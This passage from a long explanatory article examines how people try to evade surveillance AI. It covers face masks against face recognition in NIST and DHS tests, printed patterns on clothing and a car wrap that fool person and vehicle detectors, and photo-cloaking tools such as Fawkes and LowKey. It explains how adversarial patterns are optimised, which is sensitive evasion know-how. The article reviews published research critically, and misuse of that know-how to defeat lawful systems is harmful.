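| Light blue, wide, low | 0.8% | 20.5% | 3.3% |
| Light blue, round, medium | 1.4% | 43.9% | 4.4% |
| Light blue, wide, medium | 2.4% | 64.7% | 5.4% |
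| Light blue, wide, high | 4.6% | 69.7% | 9.1% |
| Black, wide, high | 5.1% | 81.2% | 14.9% |

In late 2019, whether a masked person could defeat face recognition depended far more on the software than on the mask. Someone in an ordinary medium mask had about a two-in-three chance of defeating Idemia's program and about a one-in-forty chance of defeating DeepGlint's, and could not have known which one they faced. Still, wide masks caused about twice as many failures as round ones, and most programs did worse with black masks than with light blue ones. The researchers don't know why colour matters.

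In most cases, masks slightly lowered the rate at which the programs mistook one person for another (the false match rate), usually by less than half. An operator could therefore lower the threshold a little for masked faces, but not nearly enough to undo a 25-fold rise in failures.

### The repair took about four months

The follow-up, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), came out in November 2020 and covered 152 programs, 65 of them submitted after mid-March. The median failure rate on masked faces was about 25% lower among the new programs than among the old ones.

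Results varied widely around that modest figure. Idemia's failure rate with a medium, wide, light-blue mask fell from 64.7% to 5.4%. A Fujitsu research centre's rate fell from 50.5% with a February 2020 program to 4.3% with one from September. Awidit Systems' old program failed on 86% of masked faces, and its new one failed on 87%. Some newer programs that were good on bare faces still failed on 10% to 40% of masked ones.

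Some of the weaker developers caught up in 2020, but DeepGlint's program from November 2019, before the pandemic, still had the lowest failure rate on that mask. Face recognition could already cope with masks fairly well in 2019, but most developers had no reason until then to make sure their programs could.

We can estimate how long developers took to respond from the submission dates. NIST counts programs as pre-pandemic if they arrived before mid-March 2020, roughly when masks began to spread outside Asia. The earliest of the newer programs in the report arrived on 24 June, and Idemia's much improved one arrived on 6 July, a little under four months after the cutoff. Hong Kong's government took about as long to ban masks.

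It is a minimum, though. NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces* notes that a submission doesn't show whether a program is in any commercial product, and customers still had to buy and install the new versions. The starting date is also debatable, because Idemia submitted its older program on 11 October 2019, a week after Hong Kong's mask ban, when pictures of masked protesters had already been in the news for months. The repair took 13 months if counted from the first marches.

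Part of the improvement may have nothing to do with masks, since software was improving anyway and Ngan and colleagues did not know which programs developers had designed for covered faces. But general progress is unlikely to explain why Idemia's failures fell by a factor of 12 on masked faces and only halved on bare ones.

### Why it was so quick

In Hong Kong in 2019, the people wearing masks were those the operator wanted to identify against their will. During the pandemic in 2020, they were travellers at passport gates and employees at office doors, who wanted the machine to recognise them. The companies' customers now had a product that failed on its ordinary users. NIST ran its tests with the Department of Homeland Security, including Customs and Border Protection. It told developers in advance that it would test their existing programs on masked faces, invited them to submit new ones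 built for the purpose, and published the results with each developer named.

The repair was also technically easy. To train a network on masked faces, a developer needs many pictures of masked people whose identities are known. Collecting those would take a long time, but any developer could draw masks on old training photographs, much as NIST did for its test. The existing identity labels would still be correct.

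And a mask leaves the eyes, eyebrows and forehead showing. Ngan and colleagues sketch how a program could make use of that:

1. Check whether the face in the new picture has a mask on.
2. If it doesn't, compute one set of features from the whole face and another from the region around the eyes. If it does, compute only the second set.
3. Compare whole faces when both pictures are bare, and eye regions otherwise.

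The third step avoids comparing a strip of blue cloth with somebody's chin.

When both pictures showed a masked face, however, most programs wrongly matched strangers 10 to 100 times as often as when only one did, presumably because two people wearing the same mask share most of what the camera can see. An operator who built a watchlist from pictures of masked protesters would risk many false alerts. Only two programs, from Idemia and the company Pensees, kept the rate about constant.

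Tests with drawn masks may also overstate how well the software works. Drawn masks fit every face and have no folds or patterns, and a program trained on them should do particularly well in such tests.

### Tests with real masks

The Department of Homeland Security tested face recognition on people wearing real masks at its 2020 Biometric Technology Rally. The rally ran 582 volunteers from 60 countries past six camera systems over ten days, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications. The organisers paired each camera system with ten matching programs, making 60 combinations. The median combination identified about 93% of people without masks and 77% of people with them, and the best identified about 100% and 96%, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DHS finds facial recognition tech in COVID-19 mask wearers up to 96%*.

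The worst combination identified only 4% of masked people. VentureBeat's *The U.S. Department of Homeland Security tested technology* reports that the cameras failed to take a picture of 14% of masked volunteers. NIST could not have found that problem because its masks were drawn onto existing photographs. Volunteers with darker skin had more errors in both taking and matching the picture. One of the organisers explained in Biometric Update's *DHS finds masks cause jump in face biometrics errors for some races* that a bright white mask against darker skin upsets the contrast around the face.

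At the 2021 rally, systems identified masked people 86% of the time on average and unmasked people 95% of the time, according to Biometric Update's *DHS biometric rally 2021 results show accuracy gains*. That nine-point gap was down from about 16 points in 2020, but the comparison is rough because the 2020 figures are medians.

NIST continued its own test. *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a summary by Neurotechnology, a company whose own program came third, reports that in December 2023 the most accurate of 263 submissions failed on 0.60% of masked faces and 0.13% of unmasked ones. A mask still made failure more than four times as likely, but failures were rare even with masks. The best program of 2023 missed masked faces about a quarter as often as the best of 2020, even though the threshold was ten times stricter, allowing one false match in a million.

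### Where a mask still helps

These figures all come from people who were facing the camera and trying to be recognised. When someone looks down while walking past a camera on a pole, the software gets a smaller, more tilted image of the eye region, the only part of the face that a mask leaves visible. NIST also didn't test masks together with anything that covers the eyes, such as the dusty goggles in Petrelli and colleagues' study.

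The length of the watchlist matters even more. NIST's threshold in 2020 allowed one false match per 100,000 comparisons. The police list in the British tests had about 180,000 pictures, so at that rate each innocent passer-by would set off an average of 180,000 × 0.00001 = 1.8 false alerts. To stay within the College of Policing's limit of one false alert per thousand passers-by, the software could make only about one false match in 180 million comparisons. This calculation is rough because real comparisons are not independent, but it shows that live surveillance needs a far stricter threshold than a passport gate does. People in masks already get lower scores, so a program that fails on 0.6% of masked travellers at a gate could miss a much larger share of masked people in a crowd.

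A mask, then, seems to protect people fairly well against bulk scanning from a distance but poorly against an operator who has a good picture and time to look at it. This protection may also weaken over time, because an operator who keeps pictures of masked protesters can search them again with newer software, much as Petrelli and colleagues did with their old videos.

### Phones at arm's length

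In the United States, face recognition has since moved from fixed cameras to officers' phones. By July 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using technology built for the border to identify migrants, activists and protesters on the street, according to Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025). When an officer points a phone at someone, the app, Mobile Fortify, searches government databases and shows the person's biographical details and whether they are under an order of removal (Cox, *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, 2026). Agents have used it on American citizens, and it has made mistakes.

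Agents relied on the app in early 2026 during Operation Metro Surge, an immigration campaign in Minnesota that led to about 4,000 arrests, according to a City of Minneapolis estimate. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) argue in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* that the app turned immigration enforcement into a wider dragnet that reached citizens as well as immigrants.

ICE also plans to give a second app to potentially more than a thousand local police agencies, with access to hundreds of millions of images. Some local forces already had access to an ICE face recognition app by June 2026 (Anderson, 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*). Nate Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union told Cox that the system keeps people's data for 15 years, which is long enough for better software to appear.

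A mask is much less useful here than against a fixed camera. The officer chooses the distance and angle, can try again if the first picture fails, and can tell the person to take the mask off. Whether that person may refuse depends on the law, regardless of how good the software is.

### Masks on both sides

The agents wear masks too, for much the same reason as protesters, since anyone with a phone can film an officer and try to identify them. California passed one law against face masks on federal agents and another requiring visible identification. The Trump administration refused to comply, arguing that the laws could lead to harassment and violence against agents.

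The states have lost in court so far. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that New York could not ban federal agents' face coverings or make them show identification (ABC News, 2026, *Judge rules New York can’t ban federal agents from wearing face coverings*). California's mask law was already on hold when an appeals court blocked the state's identification law (McMorris, 2026, *Appeals Court Blocks ICE ID Requirement*). In November Judge Christina Snyder permanently barred California from enforcing either law (Velie, 2026, *Judge bars California from unmasking ICE agents*).

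Protesters, by contrast, have been told not to wear masks. In June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, President Trump declared that masks would no longer be allowed at protests. His declaration was not a law, but some places do have laws against masks. In 2024, Nassau County, outside New York City, made it a crime to hide your identity behind a mask in public. The law has exceptions for health and religion, and the maximum penalty is a year in jail. The agents' victories are unlikely to help anyone charged under it, because the Justice Department argued in California that a state may not interfere with federal operations, and a protester can't use that argument.

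## Patterned clothing and car wraps against street cameras

A street camera records whoever goes by, so its software first has to find the people in the picture. A program called a person detector does this by marking where human bodies appear, without identifying anyone. Since 2019, several research groups have printed patterns on cardboard and clothing to make these detectors miss the person holding or wearing them. In August 2026, Bill Swearingen, a computer security specialist in Kansas City, began selling such clothes to the public.

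A person detector can mark somebody who is walking away from the camera, when face recognition has no face to work with. A detection alone shows only that a person was there. Operators use it to decide which footage to save, when to raise an alarm and which part of the picture to pass to other software. If a system searches for faces only inside the bodies it has found, a shirt that hides the body from the detector also protects the face. If a separate face detector searches the whole picture, the shirt may not help. Swearingen discussed why evading person detection and evading face recognition are different problems in an interview for Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?* That title, which he also gave to a conference talk, makes the two easy to confuse.

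### How a pattern hides a body

Much of the research uses YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of free object detectors. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes how the second version, YOLOv2, works. It divides the picture into cells of 32 by 32 pixels and proposes five boxes for each cell. In a picture 416 pixels square, that makes 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 boxes. Each box gets a score for how likely it is to contain an object, and more scores for what kind of object it might be. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold and, where several of the remaining boxes overlap, keeps only the one with the highest score.

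A detector is much harder to defeat than a program that gives each picture a single label. Wu, Lim and colleagues point out in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) that hundreds or thousands of a detector's boxes may overlap one person, and that a pattern has to suppress all of them. Suppose three boxes around a man in a plain shirt score 0.93, 0.88 and 0.71, and the threshold is 0.50. The software reports the first box and drops the other two as duplicates. If a pattern on the shirt lowers the first two scores to 0.20, the software reports the third box instead, so it still detects the man.

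Researchers search for a pattern by large-scale trial and error. They paste a candidate onto photographs of people, run the detector and record the highest score that remains in each photograph. If the boxes in a photograph score *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on up to *s*ₙ, this is max(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ), and the researchers try to reduce its average over all the photographs. If they have a copy of the model, they can calculate which changes will lower this average. Otherwise, they have to try changes and keep those that help. Testing each candidate on many people, at different sizes, tilts and brightnesses, makes the final pattern less likely to work in only one photograph.

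### From cardboard to cotton

Thys and two colleagues at KU Leuven in Belgium used this method to design a cardboard square about 40 centimetres wide. They first pasted the design digitally onto photographs of pedestrians, all of whom YOLOv2 had detected. With the patch in place, the detector found only 26% of them. With a square of random noise instead, the detector still found 87%, so covering part of the body accounted for 13 points of the drop and the design for the other 61.

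The physical test was much less thorough. Thys and colleagues printed the patch, filmed people holding it and reported that it seemed to work quite well, but they did not count how often it worked. The patch had to be in the right position on the body, and it worked poorly against Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design. They suggested that a T-shirt might work too.

In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019), Xu, Zhang and colleagues designed a printed T-shirt to hide its wearer from person detectors. Their main difficulty was that cloth wrinkles as the wearer moves, which distorts the print. They filmed people walking in checkerboard shirts, measured how the squares shifted from frame to frame, and included those distortions in their search for a pattern that would fool the detector. To test the finished shirt, they filmed two or three people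 walking together, one of them wearing it. A frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer and still found the person in ordinary clothes.

The table gives the share of frames in which each attack succeeded against YOLOv2. For a fair comparison, the team recomputed the Leuven patch on their own footage and printed it on a shirt.

| Pattern | On screen | Indoors | Outdoors | New places and people | All real-world tests |
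|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leuven patch, recomputed | 24% | 19% | 17% | 17% | 18% |
| T-shirt, wrinkles ignored | 48% | 39% | 36% | 34% | 37% |
| T-shirt, wrinkles included | 74% | 64% | 47% | 59% | 57% |

The best shirt was a real advance, since it hid a moving person in more than half of the frames. But a camera takes many pictures of each passer-by, and the operator may need only one detection. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, argue that most such patterns fail to keep a person hidden through a long video, as the body turns and the cloth moves, because designers optimise them one frame at a time. Xu and colleagues also required a score of at least 0.7 for a detection, so an operator with a lower threshold would presumably have caught the wearer more often.

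The shirt's success also depended heavily on the detector. A pattern made for one of the team's two detectors succeeded in only 10–13% of frames on the other, even on screen. A single pattern computed against both succeeded in 53% of on-screen frames with YOLOv2 and 47% with Faster R-CNN, compared with 74% and 61% for patterns made for each alone. One pattern can therefore work on more than one model, but it may be weaker on each.

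### What the street does to a pattern

Distance is the simplest problem. If a woman 170 centimetres tall is 400 pixels tall in a picture, each centimetre of her shirt covers about 2.4 pixels, and the camera can just record stripes a centimetre wide. If she stands four times as far away, a centimetre covers about 0.6 pixels, and the stripes blur into an even grey. Xu and colleagues found that their shirt worked well up to about four metres from the camera, but beyond seven metres the camera could not record the pattern clearly. A camera on a pole across the road may well be farther away.

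Success also fell sharply once the wearer stood at 30 degrees to the camera, because part of the print was out of view. Sitting down had a similar effect and cut success to 32%. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) addressed the angle problem by covering whole T-shirts, skirts and dresses with a continuous texture, so that some of it faces the camera from any side. Changing light probably explains much of the drop in success from 64% indoors to 47% outdoors. Printing also causes problems because printers can't reproduce every colour on a screen.

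Wu and his co-authors tried to find out which of these problems matters most. They printed photographs of people, dressed these "paper dolls" in paper versions of the patterns, and photographed them. The dolls had no loose cloth and didn't move, yet the patterns worked only slightly better on them than on large posters that people held up outdoors and indoors. The team therefore attributed most of the loss in effectiveness to the way a camera turns a scene into pixels, adjusts the picture and compresses the file, which better fabric probably wouldn't fix.

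They also photographed a person wearing patterned shirts at ten locations. The best shirts defeated YOLOv2 about half the time, close to the T-shirt result, but did not transfer well to other detectors. Transfer had seemed much easier in on-screen tests, which the team scored by average precision, a measure out of 100 that reflects both missed people and false detections. A pattern computed on YOLOv2 lowered the newer YOLOv3's score from 81.6 to 18.1, while a plain grey patch lowered it only to 65.6. On-screen tests can therefore badly overstate how many systems a garment will defeat.

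Accounting for wrinkles when designing the patterns raised real-world success from 37% to 57% for Xu and colleagues, but it made Wu and colleagues' patterns worse, apparently because it made the search for a good pattern harder. The results may differ because Xu's team measured the wrinkles of real shirts, whereas Wu's team simulated random crumpling.

These researchers counted their physical results, but *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020), a review of papers in this field, found that tests billed as "real world" were usually minimal, gave few details about the people involved and were often an afterthought. Petrelli and colleagues make a similar point about faces, saying that computed changes to digital images work well but don't capture the complexity of live recognition.

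### Printing number plates on a dress

Kate Rose, a clothing designer, took the opposite approach in August 2019, when she introduced garments covered in pictures of number plates at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas. One design spelled out the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches, in the style of a 1960s California plate. Rose sold the clothes under the name Adversarial Fashion, according to Tom's Guide's *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion*.

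Rose's clothes target automated plate readers and don't hide the wearer. These readers photograph passing cars, convert the letters and digits on their plates to text, and store the result with a time and place. A reader that misreads the print on a dress as a row of plates adds false entries to the database. Flooding the database this way is much easier than hiding a person, because the print only has to resemble a plate closely enough for the software to read it as one. Rose still needed a lot of trial and error with free plate-reading software. Some fonts failed, and some fabrics and weaves worked better than others.

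A picture of the software reading plates off a shirt shows that the trick can work, but not that it harms an operator. A few wearers would add very little to a database of passing traffic. An operator could also delete entries that match no registered vehicle, including most of those created by the fragments of the Constitution printed on the clothing. Rose published instructions for making more garments, but many more people would have to follow them to flood a database. She also wanted to strike back at a technology she considered intrusive and insecure, which a garment can do even if it doesn't damage the database.

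### 31 million tests and one Toyota

Swearingen's project, noRecognition, aims to hide people and cars from detectors. The technology site TechSpot, drawing on a TechCrunch report, says he felt uneasy about attending a protest because cameras might track him, and then spent a year at home building a system that designs patterns automatically. In a process Swearingen calls teaching the model "how to paint", the system tests a pattern on a detector, adjusts it if the detector still finds the person or car underneath, and tries again.

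The clothing range is a neck gaiter, a T-shirt and a sweatshirt. *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) reports that the crowdfunding campaign had a goal of $5,000 and had raised $194,103 from 1,138 backers by 4 September, a day before it closed. That is about $171 per backer. Swearingen first tried a series of designs that failed, including shirts printed with text or dozens of faces, according to the security news site Dark Reading, which rawveg cites. He settled on dense geometric noise.

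Almost all of the evidence comes from digital tests, and Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) puts the total at 31.7 million. News reports say that Swearingen's patterns beat all 11 models he tried. "I have beat every model I have tested," he told Fast Company Middle East, "so beating a single model is a solved problem for me." But he is still looking for one pattern that works across many models at once, which is what a buyer needs.

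The 11 models also do different jobs. hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), an amateur radio site's summary of the project's research, lists five person detectors, four face detectors and two face recognition models. A recognition model normally receives only a cropped picture of the face, which would leave out a pattern on a T-shirt but include a neck gaiter pulled up over the nose.

The same summary reports that in simulations with a garment covering the whole body, YOLOv5, a free detector, missed the wearer 90% of the time. Another person detector, which Swearingen extracted from the software of commercial cameras already in use, missed the wearer in 148 of 240 trials, or 61.7%. This second test is better than most academic ones because operators actually use the model. But the detector still found the wearer in the other 92 trials, even though the simulations had no wrinkled cloth, bad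 light or physical camera to interfere with the pattern.

Swearingen's controls, as hamradio.my describes them, are sensible. He compares each pattern with a plain black garment of the same size, to separate the effect of the design from that of covering the body, and tests it on people who were not in the search. However, the 61.7% is the raw rate, so anyone estimating the pattern's own effect would have to subtract the black garment's rate.

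Other descriptions of the work made it sound closer to a test of live systems. In *Black Hat Talks I'm Excited to Attend This Year (Kymberlee's version)*, Price previewed Swearingen's 6 August talk at Black Hat, a security conference held the same week as DEF CON. Price wrote that Swearingen was testing patterns on the same model architectures that run inside Clearview AI, the body cameras of the police supplier Axon, and the systems of the data company Palantir. An architecture is only the layout of a network, so two companies can train the same one on different pictures and get models with different weaknesses. The talk was also due to end with a live demonstration of ten models failing in front of a printed pattern, though a conference stage is a much easier setting than a street.

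Engineers at SwRI, an American research institute, designed patterns that make detectors miss a vehicle, mistake it for something else or place it in the wrong spot. Later, in the only reported test on a live commercial system, Swearingen and Donut Media, which makes videos about cars, wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns for DEF CON and drove it past a Flock Safety camera. Flock sells plate-reading cameras to police across the United States, and officers can check the passing plates against law enforcement databases.

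*An "invisible" car?* (Cluley, 2026) reports that the camera filmed the Yaris but its software logged nothing. Swearingen told TechCrunch, "We proved it was effective," and added that the wheels had been a challenge. The wrap didn't cover the number plate, so if the report is right, the software failed to record a car with a readable plate, probably because it has to find a vehicle before it reads the plate.

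This is an impressive demonstration, but it doesn't give a success rate. A proper trial would send the same car past the same camera many times, with and without the wrap, at different speeds and in different light. Someone independent would also check the log. Neither Cluley nor TechSpot explains how Swearingen knew what the software had recorded. *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (Tsui, 2026) describes the rollout of Flock's cameras as full of "dangerous inaccuracies", so an occasional missed car would not be surprising even without the wrap.

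The test also provides very little evidence about whether the clothes work, because a wrap on a rigid car doesn't wrinkle and has far more room for a pattern than a T-shirt. None of the coverage includes a success rate for the garments in front of a live commercial camera.

In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls the market mostly "security theater" and writes that "without serious testing, there is no reason to trust the technology". He adds that even a tested garment may stop working when the operator installs new software. Distrust seems the right default for anyone who would be in real trouble if a camera identified them. For someone who mainly wants to object to surveillance, the clothes can still express that objection, as CV Dazzle did after it no longer fooled the software.

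### What operators can do

Flock does not appear to have responded publicly to the demonstration, but its chief executive, Garrett Langley, commented that month on a wave of vandalism against the cameras. He said that people with concerns should take them to their city council, according to OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026). Many people had already done so. OPB cites a count by the campaign group DeFlock of at least 100 cities that have switched off cameras or cancelled contracts with Flock or similar companies. Cancelling a contract protects everyone in town from those cameras, not only people who wear patterned clothing.

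Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reports that when Cap_able, an Italian fashion company, advertised patterned clothes in 2023 as protection against face recognition, the recognition company NtechLab said its technology worked anyway. Both companies had products to sell, so an unsupported claim from either is weak evidence.

Developers could retrain their detectors on pictures of the patterns, as they could with masks. Swearingen expects this and keeps his strongest patterns offline so that camera companies can't train on them. But once he sells a hoodie with a pattern on it, a camera company can buy one and train on that pattern. He says his system produces a new pattern every minute, and he planned to give each buyer a different one. This would work against a developer who trains on a single design, but perhaps not against one who trains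 on hundreds and gets a model that can handle the general style.

Nobody has published a test of that, and operators have less reason to respond quickly than they had with masks. About a thousand people in unusual hoodies cost a camera company almost nothing, so a pattern might keep working for a long time simply because few people wear it.

Operators can also turn to the law, at least for cars. Obscuring a number plate is illegal, so Swearingen left the one on the Yaris clear. Cluley thinks it remains to be seen whether wrapping the bodywork in a pattern meant to defeat cameras could also become an offence. Such a ban would be easier to enforce than most, because officers could easily spot a wrapped car.

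### A rare pattern is easy to search for

The patterns affect only the software. The camera still records the wearer, so an officer who watches the footage will see that person, and a newer program can search the footage later.

Flock's search tool makes conspicuous clothing a bigger risk. With a feature called FreeForm, an officer types a description and the software finds matching images. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reports that police have used it to look for people at least hundreds of times. One search was for a "heavy-set male with a black and white hat", and another for a person in an orange vest and a construction hat. Some searches mentioned race or signs of political affiliation, and some covered many hundreds of cameras at once.

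A hoodie covered in geometric noise would be very easy to describe. This might not matter if the pattern always worked, because the software would have no detections of the wearer to search. Suppose, though, that a man in a patterned hoodie walks past ten cameras, each of which misses him 61.7% of the time, as in the simulation. If the results are independent, he can expect about four detections, and his chance of getting past all ten cameras undetected is 0.617¹⁰, or about 0.8%. If only one person owns the pattern, anyone who compares the four pictures can be almost certain that they show the same man, which they couldn't be if he wore a plain grey hoodie, and the seller may have his name and address.

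Cars have the same problem. Schneier (2026), in *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates*, quotes a description of a 2024 Flock presentation on its "Vehicle Fingerprint", which lets officers search for a car by its decals, bumper stickers and roof racks when they don't have the full plate. A car fully wrapped in a one-off pattern would stand out far more than one with a bumper sticker in every picture where the detector works.

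Some researchers are trying to make the pattern less conspicuous. In *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a T-shirt that is plain black until a heating unit in the fabric warms the dye and brings out a pattern. The wearer would attract no attention while the heating was off, but would have to know where the cameras were to switch it on in time.

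## Altered photographs against face search engines

Patterned clothing can protect people only in pictures taken while they wear it. A face search engine works from pictures that are already online, often posted by friends. Since 2020, several research groups have developed tools that slightly alter a photograph before its owner posts it, to keep a search engine from using it to recognise the person later. The early tools worked against some of the software in use at the time, but an operator can keep an altered photograph for years and try better software on it.

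### What the search engines hold

Someone who uploads a snapshot of a stranger to a face search engine gets back other pictures of that face and the web pages they came from. GZERO Media's *Your face is all over the internet* gives the example of an old wedding album that reveals the stranger's name. Anyone can use PimEyes, while Clearview AI's customers are mostly police and government agencies.

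Slashdot's *Clearview AI Has New Tools To Identify People in Photos* reports that Clearview's collection had passed 10 billion images by October 2021, more than three times the figure reported in 2020. The title of a later Czech article that covers Clearview, Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*, means "60 billion faces". Kimery (2026) reports in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* that the company has also built a prototype that could extend a face match into automated research on a person's background and associates.

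### How Fawkes alters a photograph

Fawkes is a free program from the University of Chicago, described by Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*. It makes small changes to a photograph's pixels, which the researchers call a cloak. The aim is to give the operator a misleading feature vector for the user's face. The program works in three steps:

1. It compares the user's photographs with those of many other people and picks someone whose features are very different. In one demonstration, the researchers cloaked pictures of the actress Gwyneth Paltrow using the actor Patrick Dempsey.
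2. For each photograph, it searches for pixel changes that move the feature vector towards the other person's.
3. It limits those changes so that people will hardly notice them.

The program looks for the cloak *δ* that minimises the distance between Φ(*t*) and Φ(*x* + *δ*) while keeping the visible change below a set limit. Here *x* is the user's photograph, *t* is the other person's, and Φ is the network that computes feature vectors.

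If an operator collects only cloaked photographs of a user, its system learns the wrong features for her. When a street camera later takes an ordinary picture of her, the picture's vector is far from the ones stored under her name, so the system should match her to somebody else or to nobody.

In laboratory tests, face recognition systems failed to recognise at least 95% of ordinary pictures of a cloaked user, even when the operator's network differed from the one used to compute the cloaks. Shan and colleagues also tried three commercial services, using 50 cloaked photographs of one co-author for the database and 32 ordinary ones for the searches. A basic cloak protected all the test pictures on Microsoft's service, 34% on Amazon's and none on Face++, a Chinese service. A stronger cloak, computed on a network trained to resist small changes, protected all the pictures on all three services,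 but this test covered only one person's face.

The tool was much weaker when the operator also had ordinary, uncloaked photographs of the user. Protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of her stored pictures were uncloaked. Shan and colleagues proposed opening a second account under another name and filling it with pictures altered to resemble the user's real features. This kept protection above 80% even when half of her own pictures were uncloaked, but few people are likely to make that effort.

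*Image "Cloaking" for Personal Privacy* (jake, 2020) announced Fawkes on the technology news site LWN on 22 July 2020. It had nearly 100,000 downloads by 3 August, according to the University of Chicago's computer science department (UChicago CS). Downloads reached half a million by spring 2021 and 840,000 by May 2022. Nobody knows how many of the people who downloaded it went on to cloak all their photographs, as the method requires.

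### LowKey and a harder test

In *LowKey*, Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) criticised the Chicago team's tests of Fawkes. The commercial tests used a database of only 50 images and counted only the top match, whereas police often look through a list of candidates. Fawkes was also designed mainly against an operator who trains a model on each person's photographs, but large systems usually use an already trained network and look for the nearest stored vectors.

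LowKey is a web tool that alters a photograph so that its vector moves away from the original's in four face recognition networks at once, which helps the alteration work against other networks. It also computes the effect on a blurred copy, so that a search engine's operator can't remove the protection simply by blurring the picture.

The team altered the database photographs of 100 people and then searched for them with ordinary pictures. The Amazon test used more than 100,000 images of 530 celebrities and a million pictures of strangers, while the Microsoft test left out the strangers. The table gives the share of searches that found the right person.

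| Service and measure | Unaltered photographs | Altered with Fawkes | Altered with LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, top match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, top 50 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, top match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

On Amazon's service, Fawkes made almost no difference to whether the right person appeared in a list of 50 candidates. LowKey was extremely effective, but its changes were easier to see. Biometric Update's *Webtool changes headshots just enough to trick face biometrics scrapers* compared LowKey's effect to poor digital ageing and judged an altered picture of Tom Hanks not believable.

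### The user has to move first

A few months later, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argued that no tool of this kind can protect people for long, however well it does on the day of release. Their argument depends on the order of events:

1. The user chooses an alteration and posts the photograph. She can't test it against the operator's model, which is secret.
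2. The operator copies the photograph. From then on, she can't change that copy.
3. The operator chooses a model afterwards, and can choose again whenever a better one appears.
4. Her face changes slowly, so a photograph from her twenties can still identify her in her thirties.

The alteration therefore has to defeat every model the operator might use for years, because the operator needs only one that works. Ordinary progress in face recognition may eventually supply that model, even if the operator doesn't know the tool exists. An operator who doesn't want to wait can download the tool, alter some photographs and train a model on them.

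Suppose Rosa posts photograph A, altered with the first version of a tool, in year 0. In year 1 she posts photograph B, altered with an improved version. A search engine stores both photographs and installs a new model in year 2. The table shows invented scores for a search with an ordinary street picture of her. A score above 0.60 counts as a match.

| Stored photograph | Old model | New model, year 2 |
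|---|---|---|
| A, posted in year 0 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| B, posted in year 1 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Result of the search | No match | Match with A |

Photograph B resists even the new model, but that doesn't help Rosa, because the engine returns her name as soon as one stored picture matches. Updating the tool protects only the photographs she posts afterwards. Deleting photograph A from her account doesn't remove the engine's copy.

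The alteration on A is less likely to still work as time passes. If each year brought an independent 20% chance of a model that defeats it, the chance that it still worked after ten years would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

A live camera that keeps no footage is different because it leaves later models nothing to search. If Rosa walks past it in year 0 in a disguise that defeats the current model, the system discards her picture. If the disguise stops working in year 2, she can change it before her next walk. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that the order of moves here favours the evader, since the operator has to commit to a model before she chooses what to wear. She still has to find a disguise that works, and wearers of face paint could seldom check whether theirs did. If the camera does keep its footage, a later model can search it for her, just as it could search a photograph she had posted.

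### What the experiments found

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the argument on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each run, they treated one celebrity as the user and altered all of that person's pictures in the database. They averaged the results over 20 users. The tools worked against an older network called WebFace. The search misidentified 55–77% of the users' new, unaltered pictures, compared with 8% for people who had altered nothing.

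The researchers then ran the public tools on photographs of 265 other celebrities and trained WebFace to give the altered and original versions similar vectors. Afterwards it recognised the tools' users as well as it recognised anyone else. This countermeasure needs little computing, since the extra training took only 500 steps of 32 pictures each. They also trained a detector that picked out altered photographs with 99.8% accuracy. An operator could use such a detector to discard altered pictures of a person and keep any unaltered ones, or to find out who was trying to hide.

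Waiting for newer networks also worked, at least against Fawkes. The original version, from July 2020, failed against almost every network except WebFace, which it had been designed to fool. An April 2021 update fooled several more, including Celeb1M, which it fooled every time. But it failed against MagFace, which other researchers had published the month before. When half of a user's pictures carried the original cloak and half the updated one, even Celeb1M misidentified only 6% of her new pictures, much as in Rosa's case.

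LowKey lasted better, defeating every conventional face recognition network in the study, including MagFace. To beat it, the researchers adapted CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI had released in the same month as LowKey, and got the error rate down to 16%. They knew of no face recognition system built on CLIP at the time, and their version was slightly less accurate than the best networks on ordinary pictures. The result shows that a new kind of model could defeat LowKey, but not that any operator had one. The lower accuracy need not stop an operator from using such a model, because a system can run its best network first and use the more resistant one only when the first gives an uncertain result.

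To study the effect over a longer period, the team altered pictures of everyday objects to fool four image classifiers from 2015. Their top-five accuracy, meaning how often the correct answer was among a model's five best guesses, fell from 93% to zero. A model from late 2015 scored 36% on the same altered pictures, and one from October 2020 scored 86%. Nobody had trained the 2020 model to resist this attack, so ordinary progress had undone most of its effect in five years.

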